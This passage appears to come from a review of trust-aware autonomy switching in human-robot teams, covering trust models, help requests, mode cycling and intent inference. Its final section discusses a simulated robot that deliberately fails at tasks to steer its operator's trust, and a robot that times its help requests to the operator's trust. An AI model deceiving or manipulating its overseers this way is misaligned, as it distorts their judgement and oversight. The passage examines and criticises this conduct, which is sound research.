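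This controller introduced switching of its own. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the display sometimes changed rapidly between buildings. They had fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it can't predict any effect the changes themselves have on trust or workload. The display can change even when trust doesn't, because the rule also depends on the current recommendation and on whether the previous one was right, and both vary by chance.

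Their planning method also assumes that trust and workload will become fully known after the next step. The program therefore never chooses a display just to learn more about the person's trust, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot used the can for that purpose. If a planner that made this assumption controlled the search robot's mode, it would not offer a short autonomous run as a test, though an operator stuck in manual mode may need one.

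### Asking before switching

A robot can also ask the operator to take over, instead of waiting for her to interrupt. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied this in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, using a simulated wheeled robot whose arm collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded in 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard trials, in which an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path. The supervisor could leave the robot alone or interrupt it, and had to collect the object with a joystick if the robot asked for help.

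Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a POMDP with high and low trust levels to data from 33 people. In hard trials, people left the robot alone 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. A success in a hard trial raised low trust to high with a probability of 0.64, while a success in an easy trial did not raise it. A request for help in a hard trial raised it with a probability of 0.13, but the stated uncertainty was 0.17, so requests may not have raised trust.

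The later experiment in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* gave 11 people a second task, following a moving ball with a mouse. It modelled trust on a scale from 0 to 10. After each trial, trust keeps 92% of its old value and gains or loses a fixed amount:

| Event | Change added to trust |
|---|---|
| Robot succeeds, hard trial | +0.78 |
| Robot fails, hard trial | −0.43 |
| Robot asks for help, hard trial | +0.52 |
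| Robot asks for help, easy trial | +0.26 |
| Supervisor interrupts | −0.12 |

Requests can lower trust even though their numbers are positive, because trust also loses 8% of its value each time. A request raises trust only if trust is below 6.5 (0.52/0.08) in a hard trial or 3.25 in an easy one. Average ratings after a request were about 7, so requests would have slightly lowered a typical participant's trust, though less than interruptions would.

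These numbers also give rough values of p_A and p_M for the two-mode model. If the robot attempted every hard object without interruption, average trust would approach (0.75 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.43)/0.08, or 6.0. If it always asked for help, trust would approach 6.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this makes p_A 0.60 and p_M 0.65, and interruptions would lower p_A further. This is opposing feedback, so a threshold between the two levels could make the robot alternate between trying and asking. A band wider than the gap between p_A and p_M would stop the regular cycle, but one failure can lower trust from 6.5 to 5.55, so individual failures could still cause switches.

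The robot that took trust into account did better in both experiments. Eighteen people worked with each of Mangalindan and colleagues' two robots, and their median score was 84 with the one that took trust into account and 69 with the one that never asked for help. In the experiment with the second task, the medians were 65.75 and 57, and people interrupted the robots 16 and 23 times. But only five people took part in that experiment, and counting interruptions alone favours a robot that asks for help, because each request is also a handover.

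Asking may also keep the operator better informed than a silent change of mode. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, the work was more efficient and less demanding when the robot switched modes than when the operator did, but operators were less aware of the situation. With a request, she at least knows that a handover is coming. But the request still interrupts her, and a robot that asks too often would annoy her as much as one that switches too often.

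### Why looking ahead does not prevent cycling

Chen and colleagues' robot handled each object once, so its task was too short for a cycle. The shelf-collecting robot faced a long series of trials, and its optimal plan was a threshold rule. In hard trials, it attempts the object if it estimates the probability that trust is high to be above about 0.73, and otherwise asks for help.

A robot that looked only one trial ahead would use almost the same threshold. A request earns 1 point, a success earns 3 and a failure loses 4. An uninterrupted attempt therefore earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average, and an interrupted one earns nothing. Attempting is better if the supervisor leaves the robot alone more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a belief of 0.73 under the fitted probabilities. The advantage over the robot that never asked seems to have come from estimating trust rather than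 planning ahead.

With the fitted numbers, the robot would also alternate between trying hard trials and asking for help. It starts with a belief of 0.82 that trust is high. If its first hard attempt fails, the belief drops to 0.57 and the robot asks for help. Each request closes 13% of the gap between the belief and 1, so after four requests in hard trials the belief is 0.75 and the robot tries again. Once the belief is close to 1, a failure leads to only two requests. Since one attempt in four fails, the robot would keep alternating for as long as the work continued.

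While the robot is asking, it learns nothing about the supervisor's trust, because people help whether they trust it or not. Its estimate of that trust rises only because the model predicts a rise. The requests therefore work like a minimum dwell time set by the model, and an error in the model changes its length. If the model put the probability of repair at 0.30 instead of 0.13, the robot would ask twice after the first failure instead of four times. If the model put it at zero and the threshold stayed the same, the robot would ask in every later hard trial. Both values are within the stated uncertainty.

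A planner can produce a band by itself if its reward penalizes mode changes. With a penalty of 0.1 points for each change between attempting and asking, a robot that looks one trial ahead would stop attempting when its belief fell below 0.57 and resume when it rose above 0.88. Looking further ahead would spread the penalty over several trials and narrow the band. The published reward has no such penalty, so the plan has a single threshold. None of the experiments described here compares a planner with a threshold switch that has a well-chosen band, which would be a stricter test than comparing it with a robot that ignores trust.

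### Using context and intent

None of these methods corrects the mistake behind the Birmingham conflict for control, where the program treated an operator's detour as a lack of progress. Blending reduces the effect of that mistake, and asking lets the operator refuse, but the program still has the wrong goal.

Panagopoulos's switcher does take the operator's intent into account, and it ranks its switching rules by how critical the situation is. A program could infer intent much as OPTIMo infers trust. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the operator has turned aside to read a sign, and each movement toward the sign is four times as likely if she has. If the movements are independent, three of them raise the odds from 1:9 to about 7:1, a probability of 88%. The program could then recognise a detour well before the first Birmingham program had taken its 20 readings.

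This would remove one cause of switching but leave others. If the evidence for two goals is nearly equal, noise can make the program's guess jump between them, so the program switches destinations instead of modes. The program may also mistake an operator who is stuck beside the sign for one who is reading it and leave her to struggle, which is lock-in caused by too much deference. The collision override should therefore not depend on the inferred intent or the timer.

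### Does managing trust manipulate the operator?

Unlike a threshold switch, which responds to trust, a planner may act to change it. The objection is that such a robot treats the operator's judgement as something to steer. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot does this when it deliberately drops bottles it could have held. Their model works only if people don't suspect this, since they assume that teammates will not expect deliberate deception. A person watching would also wrongly conclude that the robot can't handle bottles.

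Chen and colleagues' results support having the robot match the person's trust to its performance instead of maximising trust. In 10,000 simulated runs where the robot was least reliable with the glass, planning for the team's score averaged −1.36 points and planning only for trust averaged −1.65. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first, while trust was lowest, partly because the person would then probably take over and not see it fail.

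The reply also fits the shelf-collecting experiment. Leaving the robot alone in a hard trial earned 1.25 points on average and interrupting it earned nothing, so people who came to trust it more were making better decisions. But the robot timed its requests according to people's trust, and its chance of success was 75% whether or not it asked. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people saw the requests as caution. If so, they mistook the robot's response to their own distrust for its judgement about the object.

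A planner that maximises the team's score also isn't designed to make trust accurate. It produces accurate trust when that raises the score, as the bottles example shows. It also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's ability, which Chen and colleagues' model assumes never changes. If dust blocked the search robot's scanner and the planner still predicted good driving, it would keep acting to raise trust that the operator was right to lose.

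Honest information could often serve the same purpose as deliberate failure. Chen and colleagues had their robot arm fail on purpose partly because it couldn't speak, but a screen could show that the robot drops most glasses. The robot in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* explains its refusals and tells the operator about dangers she can't see, which gives her checkable reasons to trust it.

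Researchers have studied the effect on people less than the effect on scores. Reinmund (2024) reviewed 42 papers and concluded that the effects of changing a robot's autonomy on a person's own autonomy and responsibility are underexplored. There is also a practical risk that an operator who learns the robot once failed on purpose may stop treating its real failures as evidence, which would make the planner's model of her trust wrong.
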